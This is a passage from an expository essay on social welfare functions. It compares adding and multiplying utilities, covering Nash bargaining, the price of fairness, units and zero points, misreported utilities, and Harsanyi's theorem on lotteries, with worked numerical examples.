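So with weights of w1/p1 and w2/p2, no available outcome has a larger sum than p. The argument is the same for any number of people. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses the equal-weight version to define proportional fairness. An outcome is proportionally fair if no alternative makes the percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero.

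On the quarter circle, the product with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 selects (8.94, 4.47). Dividing each weight by the corresponding utility gives 0.089 and 0.045, a ratio of two to one, and a planner who adds utilities using these converted weights chooses the same outcome. On the straight frontier, the converted weights at (5.1, 4.9) are equal, so the sum ties that outcome with every other point on the frontier. Among the three separate options (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), this conversion fails because the planner can't move part of the way from one to another.

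A planner has to know p to calculate the converted weights, so they don't make the best product easier to find. But they do show how multiplying differs from adding with fixed weights. If the available outcomes change and one person ends up worse off, that person's converted weight rises.

The same inequality guarantees everyone a minimum share of the most they could get. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and v is the best outcome for person 1, who gets M1 there. Nobody's utility is negative, so the left side is at least w1·M1/p1. The right side is 1, so p1 is at least w1·M1. If ten people have equal weights, maximizing the product gives each of them at least a tenth of the most they could have had, while maximizing the sum may give some of them nothing.

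In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist at RAND, distinguishes two reasons for comparing people's utilities in a negotiation, to make the total as large as possible and to share it equitably. He proposes accepting an outcome only if some rescaling of the utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. With equal weights, the product optimum passes this test. Dividing each person's utility by its value at p gives everyone 1 there, and by the inequality above, no other outcome has a larger rescaled total. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* compares Shapley's scaling factors to currency exchange rates. The bargaining problem determines these factors, so nobody has to know in advance how one person's utility compares with another's.

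When two people divide a resource with diminishing returns, multiplying utilities gives a compromise between adding them and equalizing them, as Rachmilevitch (2023) proves in *The Nash bargaining solution*. He also shows that this can fail for three people. Suppose the whole resource is worth 9 to the first person, 6 to the second and 1 to the third, and any fraction of it is worth that fraction of its full value. Adding gives the first person everything, so the second gets nothing. Equalizing gives each person a utility of about 0.78. Multiplying gives each person a third of the resource, so the second gets a utility of 2, more than under either of the other rules.

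### Choosing the weights afterwards

Conversely, given a Pareto-optimal outcome, one can calculate weights under which it maximizes the product. This result is central to geometric utilitarianism, the view that a group should maximize a weighted product of its members' utilities.

The calculation starts from a line that touches the set of available outcomes at the chosen point p and leaves the whole set on one side. Such a line exists because the set is convex, and its slope gives weights s1 and s2 for a sum that is largest at p. The weights for the product are then:

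w1 = s1·p1/(s1·p1 + s2·p2)

w2 = s2·p2/(s1·p1 + s2·p2)

With these weights, p has the largest product of any point on the line. No available outcome lies beyond the line, so p also has the largest product of any available outcome. For example, to select (6, 8) on the quarter circle, a planner who adds needs weights in the ratio 6 to 8, while one who multiplies needs them in the ratio 36 to 64, or 0.36 and 0.64 when scaled to sum to 1.

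The theorem requires a finite number of people and a convex, bounded set of outcomes that includes its own boundary. It also requires each person's utility to be zero at their worst available outcome, so that no utility is negative. The usual statement also excludes anyone whose utility the planner can't change, since their weight would have no effect.

If all the weights are positive, p is the only outcome that maximizes the product. If the chosen outcome leaves someone with zero utility, that person's weight must be zero, and the planner may then fail to help them even when doing so would hurt no one else. Suppose two people could each have up to 100 without reducing the other's utility. A planner who gives the second person no weight is indifferent between (100, 0) and (100, 100), and needs another rule to break the tie. Any positive weights would select (100, 100), so nobody can infer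 the weights from that choice.

The theorem supplies weights for a very selfish division as well as a generous one, so it doesn't justify any particular outcome. On a convex set, suitable weights for a sum also exist. The stronger argument for the product is that the outcome with the largest product moves continuously as the weights change, as long as they all stay positive. With a sum, a small change in the weights can make the best outcome jump from one end of a straight frontier to the other.

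Advocates of geometric utilitarianism consider this important for agreements. If two people share $100 and their utilities are proportional to money, a planner who adds never strictly prefers a compromise to both extremes. Unless the weights are equal, she gives everything to one person, and the other has no reason to accept her as an arbitrator. A planner who multiplies gives each person a share equal to their weight, so they can negotiate over shares by negotiating over weights.

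Continuity fails when weights reach zero. Suppose a planner can give one person up to $100 and must separately divide another $100 between two others, all with utilities proportional to money. If the first person's weight is 0.98 and the others have weights of 0.01 each, the others get $50 each. If their weights are 0.019 and 0.001 instead, they get $95 and $5. The split depends on the ratio of their weights, however small both become, so it has no natural value when both are zero. One remedy is to reserve a small amount of weight and divide it equally among everyone.

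### The price of fairness

Multiplying usually produces a smaller total than adding. Cao and colleagues report that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced a measure of this loss in 2011, which they called the price of fairness. It is the fraction of the largest possible total that a planner gives up by choosing a fair outcome instead. For the unweighted product and n people, they proved that:

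price of fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

The bound requires a convex set of outcomes that is bounded and includes its boundary, non-negative utilities, and the same maximum utility for everyone. Cao and colleagues found the exact worst case under the same conditions, which equals the 2011 bound when n is a perfect square and is slightly lower otherwise.

| People | Bound from 2011 | Exact worst case |
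|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% |

For two people, the loss is small even in the worst case, where u1, u2 and 0.732·u1 + u2 can each be at most 1. A planner who adds utilities chooses (1, 0.268), for a total of 1.268, while one who multiplies them chooses about (0.683, 0.5), for a total of 1.183. The inward-bending frontier √u1 + √u2 = 1 also gave both people the same maximum utility, but multiplying halved the total there. The bound doesn't cover that case because its feasible set isn't convex.

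The worst case for ten people shows why the loss grows. Three of them would reach their maximum utility of 1 with a third of a resource each, while each of the other seven would need all of it. A planner who adds utilities gives the three people a third each and the seven nothing, for a total utility of 3. A planner who multiplies utilities gives everyone a tenth of the resource, so the three have 0.3 each and the seven 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6. Equalizing utilities would give everyone 0.125 and lower the total further, to 1.25.

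A utilitarian can object that multiplying takes a total of 2.1 units of utility from three people to give a total of 0.7 to seven others. If the numbers measure welfare correctly, 1.4 units of welfare are lost. *Total utilitarianism is fine* adds that examples in favor of the product tend to assume, unrealistically, that each additional unit of a good is worth as much to a person as the last. Real people have diminishing returns, so adding their utilities already favors compromise. According to the essay, if people still prefer a fairer outcome than the one with the highest sum, whoever wrote down their utilities made a mistake.

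Diminishing returns can make adding utilities favor an even split. On the quarter circle with equal weights, adding selects that split, so fairness doesn't reduce total utility. But diminishing returns don't protect everyone who needs a lot of resources to benefit, and the seven people in the example could reasonably object to an arrangement that gives them almost nothing. Changing their utilities to include a preference for fairness is a poor answer because it brings back double counting.

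When utilities merely represent preferences, their total depends on how they are scaled, so losing 46.7 percent of it isn't clearly a loss of anything that matters. Cao and colleagues defend the assumption of equal maximums for these same cases, since anyone may then rescale the utilities until the maximums match.

The objection is strongest where the units have a meaning of their own, as in the allocation of donated kidneys. In the United States in 2021, 43,617 patients joined the waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Planners often measure the benefit of a transplant in quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life in proportion to the patient's health, so a lower total means fewer or worse years of life for patients. The most each patient could gain also differs, so the loss can exceed the percentages in the table. If one person could get at most 100 from a resource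 with constant returns and another at most 1, a planner who maximizes the product would give each of them half. The total would be 50.5 instead of 100, a loss of 49.5 percent with only two people.

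## Units and zero points

The 49.5 percent loss from evenly splitting a resource between someone who could get 100 from it and someone who could get 1 is meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same for both people. If the second person's utilities were multiplied by 100, an even split would lose nothing, although nobody's preferences would have changed. Changes of unit like this can reverse which of two options has the larger sum. They don't change which has the larger product, but moving a zero point can.

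### A split of 10

Suppose two players divide 10 units of a good, and each unit adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it. With equal weights, the sum is the same for every split, and the product is largest at 5–5.

Measuring player 1's utility in units a third as large triples all his numbers. If he gets x, the product is then 3x·(10 − x), which is still largest at x = 5. But the sum is 3x + (10 − x), or 10 + 2x, so a planner who adds utilities gives him everything.

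Adding 4 to all of player 1's utilities has the opposite effect. The sum is then 14 for every split, so the planner who adds is still indifferent. The product is (x + 4)·(10 − x), which is largest at x = 3, where both players have a utility of 7. Player 1 gets 3 units instead of 5 because the planner who multiplies treats the 4 as something player 1 already has.

| Change to player 1's utility | Split with the largest sum | Split with the largest product |
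|---|---|---|
| None | every split | 5–5 |
| Tripled | 10–0 | 5–5 |
| 4 added | every split | 3–7 |

In general, replacing each u_i with a_i·u_i + b_i, where a_i is positive, describes the same preferences. The weighted sum becomes:

(w1·a1·u1 + w2·a2·u2) + (w1·b1 + w2·b2)

The second bracket is the same for every outcome, so it can't affect the ranking. The first has the original weights multiplied by a1 and a2, which can change the ranking unless a1 = a2. A planner could undo the tripling by dividing player 1's weight by 3, but only if she knew about it.

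The weighted product uses the gains u_i − d_i, where d_i is agent i's zero point on the original scale. If u_i and d_i are both rescaled by x → a_i x + b_i, b_i cancels and each gain is multiplied by a_i, so the product changes by the same constant factor for every outcome. The weighted product therefore needs a zero point for each agent but no common unit, while the weighted sum needs a common unit but no common zero.

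Arbitrary units and offsets are common in practice. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how they distort measures of efficiency. It describes drivers who must cross an access road before reaching the network under study. Counting that road's delay raises a driver's cost without affecting the choice of route. Modelers also choose a unit when they divide all costs by the largest load.

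### How Nash's conditions lead to the product

Nash set each person's zero point at the outcome where they fail to cooperate, left the units free, and imposed three conditions on the bargain. It must be efficient, meaning that no other available bargain is better for both people. It must be symmetric, meaning that both gain the same amount whenever swapping the two people would leave the set of available gains unchanged. This condition expresses equal bargaining skill. The bargain must also be independent of unused options, meaning that if two people would agree on an outcome, they should still agree on it when some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

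Bill and Jack's barter, with gains of 12 and 5, illustrates the proof. Dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5 moves this bargain to (1, 1). As with Shapley's rescaling, no available bargain then has a total above 2. If Bill keeps the ball, for example, the gains of 14 and 4 become 1.17 and 0.8, a total of 1.97. Nash draws a square around all the available bargains, with one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2 and symmetric about the line u1 = u2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Because of independence, removing the unavailable points doesn't change this choice.

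The product is the only rule that meets the three conditions because Bill's and Jack's utilities can be rescaled separately. If the utilities had a common unit, we could not divide them by different numbers, and other rules, such as maximizing the smaller gain, would also meet the conditions.

Efficiency is less important. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that requiring both bargainers to gain from the agreement, instead of requiring efficiency, gives the same result.

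Independence is the most disputed condition. Suppose that in the split of 10, player 2 has no use for more than 5 units. The product still selects 5–5, although player 2 has lost every outcome he preferred to it and player 1 has lost none. The rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get, here 6.67 and 3.33. Like the product, it needs no common unit, but it violates independence. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, shows that a weaker version of the condition, combined with standard ones, still yields solutions with a representation like Nash's.

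### From one bargain to a ranking

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura made the product a planner's rule in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They ranked all the outcomes for a society of any size, whereas Nash selected one bargain for two people. Their zero point is an outcome among the worst imaginable for everyone, rather than a failure to agree. They assume that society prefers whatever everyone prefers, that it treats people equally, and that small changes in utilities don't cause jumps in the ranking. They also assume that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people regard those two and the zero point. Without a common unit of utility, only a ranking by the unweighted product of gains over the zero point meets all these assumptions.

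For example, a planner might compare gains of (9, 1) with gains of (3, 3). Person 1's unit is arbitrary, so dividing his gains by 3 must not affect her ranking. This turns the two outcomes into (3, 1) and (1, 3), which differ only in who gets which gain, so if she treats people equally, she must consider them equally good. She must therefore consider (9, 1) and (3, 3) equally good as well. The same argument works for any two outcomes with the same product.

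If the unit is shared and the zeros are arbitrary, the same reasoning leads to the sum. Subtracting 4 from person 1's utilities turns (9, 1) and (5, 5) into (5, 1) and (1, 5), which tie because they are mirror images. The original pairs must therefore tie too, and both add up to 10.

Kevin Roberts allowed unequal weights in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980). As Shilov and colleagues restate his results, utilities with a common unit lead to a weighted sum, and utilities without one lead to a weighted product of gains over a benchmark. Changing the unit of a person's gains adds a constant to the logarithm of those gains, so a ranking that doesn't depend on units must stay the same when such constants are added. Its indifference curves are then parallel straight lines on a graph of log gains. This makes it a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the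 same order as a weighted product of the gains.

The benchmark is essential. Without it, a planner would have to compare two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two, which is the full independence condition of social choice theory. A change of unit and zero could then turn someone's utilities of 9 and 4 into any other two numbers in the same order, so the planner would know only which outcome each person prefers. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that under this condition, any rule that works for all possible utilities and respects unanimous preferences makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Baccelli (2022) discusses this result in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*. With a benchmark at 0, the ratio of 9 to 4 stays the same under every change of unit, so the planner can use it.

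Roberts therefore weakened independence so that the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) call the product the only function that satisfies independence and respects unanimity without comparing utilities between people. This is true only if independence means Roberts's weaker condition, though they say that the benchmark is necessary.

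In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort these results into comparability classes, which describe what a planner can meaningfully compare across people. They apply these classes to owners of solar panels whose output a grid operator must curtail because the lines can't carry all of it.

| What the planner can compare across people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule | Result for solar power |
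|---|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | the same increasing function for everyone | minimum | equal curtailment |
| Nothing | a different unit and zero for each person | weighted product of gains over a benchmark | proportional fairness |
| Gains and losses | a common unit, a different zero for each person | weighted sum | least total curtailment |
| Gains, losses and levels | a common unit and a common zero | average adjusted for inequality | a compromise between efficiency and equality |

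The minimum needs an additional condition in favor of transfers to worse-off people. Without it, the planner could also maximize the median person's utility.

Even the last row rules out the product if the zero is arbitrary. Adding 4 to everyone's utility turns (9, 1) and (4, 4) into (13, 5) and (8, 8). The products change from 9 and 16 to 65 and 64, so the planner's choice reverses. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, later criticized this whole approach because even a planner who can compare both levels and differences must ignore various distributional issues. For example, she can't treat a gap between two people as more important when both are badly off, because adding the same number to everyone's utility must not change her choice.

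A planner has more objectives to choose from when utilities have both a common unit and a meaningful zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* then allows the whole family from the sum through the product to the minimum, applied to gains above the zero. The planner can still multiply because she cares about equality, but the units and zero don't require it.

### Choosing a zero point

For bargainers, the obvious zero is what each would get without an agreement, which may be the status quo or an outside option, such as another buyer's offer. Planners often choose as the zero a bad outcome that could happen to everyone. Hall and colleagues suggest complete curtailment for solar power. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* uses the cost at which a traveler would stay at home.

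An irrigation example from Shilov and colleagues shows how the choice of zero point affects an allocation. Farmers hold water rights of different sizes, and a planner doesn't know how much each farmer's crops benefit from a unit of water or how much he spent before the season. If the zero is receiving no water, the planner needs neither number, and maximizing the weighted product divides the water in proportion to the rights. If the zero were instead the farmer's position before spending anything, the planner would first give each farmer enough water to recover his expenses and then divide the rest in proportion to the rights. She would need to know both numbers, and farmers would have a reason to overstate their expenses.

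Bargainers can also gain by changing their real fallbacks. If the players in the split of 10 would get d1 and d2 without an agreement, the product (x − d1)·(10 − x − d2) is largest when player 1 gets:

x = (10 + d1 − d2)/2

Player 1 gains half a unit for every unit by which he raises his own fallback or lowers player 2's. Threatening a strike that would lower his own fallback by 1 and player 2's by 3 would therefore raise his share by 1, as long as player 2 believed the threat, and the strike would never happen. Fallbacks don't affect the ranking by the sum.

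Setting the zero at the status quo also gives everyone a veto. For traffic, Shilov and colleagues set the zero at the delays that occur without any control, so an acceptable policy must help every commuter. A reform that slightly harms one person and helps thousands of others would put that person's utility below zero, where the product no longer measures how good an outcome is. The planner can exclude such outcomes, but then has no ranking among them.

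Sometimes this excludes every option. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) studies a method for assigning products to shoppers that sets each shopper's zero at their average utility under random assignment. In one example, three shoppers all like the same product least. Whoever gets it does worse than that average, so Aldridge scores all six possible assignments 0. To compare them, she replaces every gain below 0.01 with 0.01 and reports how many people fell below zero. This gives usable scores but reintroduces the problem of units, since 0.01 is a different amount on each person's scale.

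Choosing a very low zero avoids vetoes but makes the product behave like a sum. Lowering both zeros by 4 was enough to reverse the choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4). If person i's zero is a large distance K_i below the outcomes being compared, log(u_i + K_i) is approximately log K_i + u_i/K_i. Maximizing the product is then nearly equivalent to maximizing a sum with weights w_i/K_i. The distances K_i therefore determine the rate at which one person's utility trades off against another's, even though the planner never chose that rate.

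### Normalizing utilities

If utilities have no common unit, a planner who wants to add them can create one, usually by setting each person's worst available outcome to 0 and best to 1. In the split of 10, both players' utilities then run from 0 to 1 whether or not player 1's numbers have been tripled, and every split again has the same sum.

Scaling by each person's range makes the ranking depend on options that people may never choose. Hall and colleagues give an example with costs, where lower numbers are better. Two people face costs of (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under option y and (3, 3) under option z. Each person's costs span a range of 2. Dividing each cost by that range and adding the results gives a total of 3 for both x and y. Now suppose z would cost them (1, 8) instead. The ranges become 3 and 6, and the totals are 1.33 for x and 1.67 for y. Option x is now better than y,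 although neither has changed. Anyone who can add or remove options, or misreport the cost of z, can influence the comparison.

Normalizing also assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for everyone. If a decision determines whether one person keeps her home and whether another has a shorter walk to work, both people's utilities run from 0 to 1. The assumption may be reasonable for voting, since many people think voters should have equal influence. But it is hard to defend for measuring welfare in this example, because the first person has more to lose.

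Harsanyi's theorem avoids normalizing by leaving the conversion of units to the weights, but someone still has to choose them.

### Exaggerated reports

People who report their own utilities can exploit a sum by inflating them. In the split of 10, player 1 could get everything by claiming that each unit is worth 3 to him, until player 2 claimed that each was worth 4. Elokda and colleagues make this argument about fast lanes on a highway. If a controller gives priority to the drivers with the most urgent trips, all drivers will report the greatest urgency they can. Elokda and colleagues conclude that a rule must ignore the scale of people's reports to encourage honesty.

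Rescaling a player's utility doesn't change which division maximizes the product, but a player can still gain by misreporting his utility in other ways. Suppose player 1's true utility is the square root of his share, while player 2's is proportional to his share. Maximizing the product gives player 1 only 3.33 of the 10 units, because increasing his share by 1 percent raises his utility by only about half a percent. If he claims that his utility is also proportional to his share, he gets 5. If he also invents an outside option worth 4, he gets 7.

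In an earlier version of Aldridge's matching algorithm, doubling all the numbers in one person's report could change the assignment from one with a positive product to one with a product of 0. She removed this dependence on scale by dividing every report by its length, so that only the proportions between its numbers matter. But people could still gain by misreporting the proportions. In a simulation with ten AI shopping agents competing for ten pairs of headphones, the agent for a student on a tight budget did 9.55 worse than a random assignment when it reported honestly. A search through 200,000 other possible reports found one that left it 24.06 better off than a random assignment. Such gains are possible because the algorithm condenses each report into a single score, and someone can lower their score to get an item they prefer. Not every method that maximizes a product would have this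 weakness.

But no rule for a single decision completely avoids the problem. Elokda and colleagues cite Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem about rules that choose among at least three outcomes for people with any possible utilities. If such a rule always selects efficient outcomes and nobody can ever gain by lying, it amounts to picking a dictator at random.

Repeating the decision helps. In one of their examples, half of the drivers can use the fast lane each day, and every driver has one token to spend over two days. Each trip is equally likely to be urgent or not. If access is worth more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on a non-urgent one, a driver's best strategy on the first day is to bid the token only if the trip is urgent, whatever the others do. Each driver compares only his own two trips, so nobody needs to compare his urgency with another driver's.

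### Does the product avoid comparing people?

Elokda and colleagues argue that society often can't compare people's needs, and that a benchmark allows meaningful tradeoffs without such comparisons. The argument is convincing when nobody can verify the units. A grid operator can measure how much electricity each household would lose, but not how much discomfort this would cause. Households have an incentive to exaggerate their discomfort, so the sum of their reports would be unreliable.

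The case for ignoring units is less convincing when the planner knows how people's utilities compare. Suppose two patients share a limited supply of a painkiller, and their relief is proportional to the dose. One is in agony and the other has a mild headache. If zero utility means no medicine and the weights are equal, maximizing the product gives each patient half the supply. Multiplying the first patient's utilities by 100 to reflect her greater pain does not change this split, because the product's maximum does not depend on units, even when they contain information that a doctor would consider decisive.

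The same problem remains when decisions repeat. After rescaling, a driver whose every trip is urgent looks identical to one whose trips are never urgent. Elokda and colleagues sensibly allow larger weights for emergency caregivers on fast lanes. But giving caregivers larger weights because their trips matter more than other people's still requires the planner to compare people.

Baccelli argues that relaxing independence permits comparisons between people that the full condition rules out. The product is an example. With equal weights, it treats a one percent increase in one person's utility, measured from that person's zero, as exactly as good as a one percent increase in another's, so it compares people without requiring a common unit. In the painkiller example, it implies that doubling the relief of a headache is as important as doubling the relief of agony.

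This also weakens the common argument that the product protects the worst-off person, as in the choice of (4, 4) over (9, 1). If units can't be compared, nobody knows that the person with 1 is worse off than the person with 9. Someone who favors the product because it reduces inequality needs comparable utilities, and so can't also argue that the product is necessary because utilities aren't comparable. Elokda and colleagues object to describing the product as a compromise between fairness and efficiency for this reason, since such a compromise presupposes comparisons.

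Critics of the product still have to explain where a common unit would come from when informed observers disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asks how to merge conflicting comparisons into a single set. He finds that, under mild conditions, if ratios of utility are meaningful across people, the merged comparison is a weighted product of the observers' comparisons. If only levels and differences are meaningful, one observer's opinion must prevail.

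Exchange rates illustrate why multiplying works here. Suppose one observer considers a unit of Ann's utility worth 1 unit of Bob's, and another considers it worth 4. The ordinary average is 2.5. But if they state the value of Bob's unit in terms of Ann's, their estimates are 1 and 1/4, which average 0.625 and make Ann's unit worth 1.6 of Bob's. The geometric mean gives the same exchange rate either way, because it is 2 in one direction and 1/2 in the other. A planner could use this rate to convert the utilities to a common unit and add them.

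## Lotteries and the two rules

When a decision involves chance, a planner has to decide when to apply her formula as well as which formula to use. Suppose a fair coin decides between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the alternative is (4, 4) for certain. In the ex ante approach, she first works out each person's expected utility, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and then adds or multiplies. In the ex post approach, she adds or multiplies within each possible outcome and then averages the results. With weights of 1, the values are:

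| Rule | Coin toss | Sure (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, ex ante or ex post | 10 | 8 | coin toss |
| Ex ante product | 25 | 16 | coin toss |
| Ex post product | 9 | 16 | (4, 4) |

Each person expects 5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it to a sure 4. The planner who multiplies ex post chooses the sure 4 against both their wishes. The planner who multiplies ex ante chooses the coin toss, as they wish, but she values each of its two possible results at 9, when she could have had 16 for certain. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few assumptions, only a planner who adds can avoid both problems.

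### Expected utility and independence

Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms that lead to it. The ranking must cover every pair of lotteries and be transitive. It must be continuous, so that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. It must also satisfy independence, which means that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.

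For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. If the coin lands on water, the choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she gets the drink she prefers. The same reasoning implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either of them. The ex ante product violates this, since it assigns 9 to both (9, 1) and (1, 9) but 25 to a coin toss between them.

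Axioms like independence are appealing for lotteries because the outcomes exclude each other, as Epstein and Segal (1992) point out in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A coin toss between a bottle of wine and a steak never produces half of each. Independence would be a poor rule for mixtures of goods, because a diner who likes the wine as much as the steak may well prefer half of each.

### Harsanyi's theorem

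Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries, and the planner's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He also assumed the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and to prefer one if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. These assumptions imply that she ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

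Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people by dividing fruit between them. The same proof works with numbers. Suppose each person's utility can be anything from 0 to 10, and let W(u1, u2) be the planner's utility, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (u1, u2) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (u1, 0) on heads and (0, u2) on tails. Person 1 has an even chance of u1 in both, and person 2 has an even chance of u2 in both, so neither cares which toss takes place. By the Pareto principle, the planner doesn't care either. Since she maximizes expected utility:

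½·W(u1, u2) + ½·W(0, 0) = ½·W(u1, 0) + ½·W(0, u2)

Therefore W(u1, u2) = W(u1, 0) + W(0, u2), which means that each person makes a separate contribution to the planner's utility.

The last step is to show that each contribution is proportional to the person's utility. Person 1 is indifferent between u1 for certain and a lottery that gives 10 with probability u1/10 and 0 otherwise. If person 2 gets 0 in every case, the planner must also be indifferent, so W(u1, 0) = (u1/10)·W(10, 0). Person 1's weight is therefore W(10, 0)/10, and the same argument gives person 2's weight.

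The two coin tosses also show a problem with multiplying. If u1 and u2 are both 4, each person expects 2 from either toss. A planner who multiplies utilities ex post assigns 8 to the first toss and 0 to the second, although both people are indifferent between them. A planner who multiplies ex ante assigns 4 to both, but this is not the average of the values she gives their outcomes, so she isn't maximizing expected utility.

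The proof requires outcomes such as (u1, 0) to be possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, and that the theorem holds without it, though the weights may not be unique in that case. Equal weights require a further premise, such as that swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves an outcome equally good.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. Suppose two people can keep (4, 4) or bet on the weather, which would give (6, 1) if it rains and (1, 6) if it stays dry. The first person is 90 percent sure of rain and the second is 90 percent sure of dry weather, so both expect 5.5 and want to bet. But the total will be 7 if they bet, whatever the weather, and 8 if they don't. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call this spurious unanimity, because the two people want the same thing for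 contradictory reasons. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, a planner who maximizes expected utility can't always respect their unanimous preferences, unless they disagree about every pair of options. So adding ex ante and adding ex post are also different rules when beliefs differ.

### Averaging after multiplying

A planner who favors the ex post approach has to choose among several versions of the product. With equal weights, the product, its square root (the geometric mean) and its logarithm rank sure outcomes identically, but their averages rank gambles differently. The table shows the certain utility that would be as good as each of three gambles decided by a fair coin. In the last gamble, person 2 has a utility of 4 however the coin lands.

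| Ranked by | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (9, 4) or (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people affected | 5 each | 5 each | 5 for person 1 |
| Average sum | 5 each | 5 each | 5 for person 1 |
| Average product | 3 each | 6.4 each | 5 for person 1 |
| Average geometric mean | 3 each | 5 each | 4 for person 1 |
| Average logarithm | 3 each | 3 each | 3 for person 1 |

A planner who averages products would prefer a coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) to a sure (6, 6), although both people prefer the sure (6, 6). Averaging geometric means avoids this problem, but the planner may then reject a gamble that one person wants and that affects nobody else. Averaging logarithms makes the planner more cautious than the people themselves, whether a gamble affects one of them or both. Only the sum always matches their own judgments, as Harsanyi's theorem implies.

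Among the three ex post products, the geometric mean has the strongest justification. Mongin and Pivato describe a theorem by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who required a planner to respect unanimity only when there is no risk or when everyone shares the same fate, and never to choose a lottery that turns out worse than another whatever happens. Such a planner must find, for each outcome, the utility level that she would consider just as good if everyone had it, and rank lotteries by the average of those levels. If she ranks sure outcomes by the unweighted product, that level is the geometric mean of the individual utilities.

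Other rules that favor equality conflict with people's wishes in the same way. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one coin toss gives (9, 81) or (81, 9) and another gives (25, 64) or (64, 25). Both people prefer the first toss, because each expects 45 from it and 44.5 from the second. But a planner who adds square roots, which is the CES rule with r = 1/2, prefers the second, because each of its outcomes scores 13 and each outcome of the first scores 12.

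The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico defend overriding people in such cases, because they think policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Policymakers who followed their approach would typically spend more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which threaten everyone slightly but devastate a few. The people at risk may share this reasonable concern for the eventual losers. If the numbers are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they already include each person's aversion to ending up with 1. A planner who rejects the coin toss therefore has to argue that inequality is bad even when everyone involved accepted the risk of it, since she can't claim to be protecting people from a risk they have underrated.

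### Is a fair chance worth anything?

The economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's premises in 1967. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person, which produces utilities (1, 0), or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum is 1 in both cases. Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives the second person "a fair shake". He concluded that independence, even if reasonable for individuals, doesn't apply to a planner.

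Only the ex ante product ranks the coin toss above (1, 0), as he does. It assigns 0.25 to the coin toss and 0 to (1, 0), whereas the ex post product assigns 0 to both.

Epstein and Segal cite a court case in support of randomizing. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly because only a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing, and partly because it prevents favoritism. A planner who adds utilities can also give the second reason, since a biased official is likely to produce bad results.

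Harsanyi replied in 1975 that planners are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. As Mongin and Pivato report, Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, namely what those standards are. Harsanyi also replied that a natural lottery has already taken place. Before people know who they will be, each has the same chance of becoming the person who gets the good, so a second, "bureaucratic" lottery adds nothing. As an example, he argued that hardly anyone thinks it would be fairer to redistribute genes at random by genetic engineering than to accept the random distribution people are born with.

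Preferring a coin toss to (1, 0) also creates a practical difficulty, because it seems that a planner should toss again as soon as the first person wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal show how the ex ante product leads a planner to abandon her plan in a similar way. Two people are to share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. At the start, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then expects 7, for a product of 49. Suppose person 1 wins the health. Keeping to the plan now gives (12, 2), with a product of 24, so the planner prefers to give person 2 all the money, which gives (10, 3), with a product of 30.

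Their solution is for the planner to remember what could have happened. If the coin had landed the other way, the utilities would have been (2, 12). Adding these to the actual utilities makes the product 14 × 14 = 196 if she keeps to the plan and 12 × 15 = 180 if she gives person 2 the money, so she keeps to the plan. For the same reason, she doesn't toss the coin again for someone who has already had a fair chance and lost.

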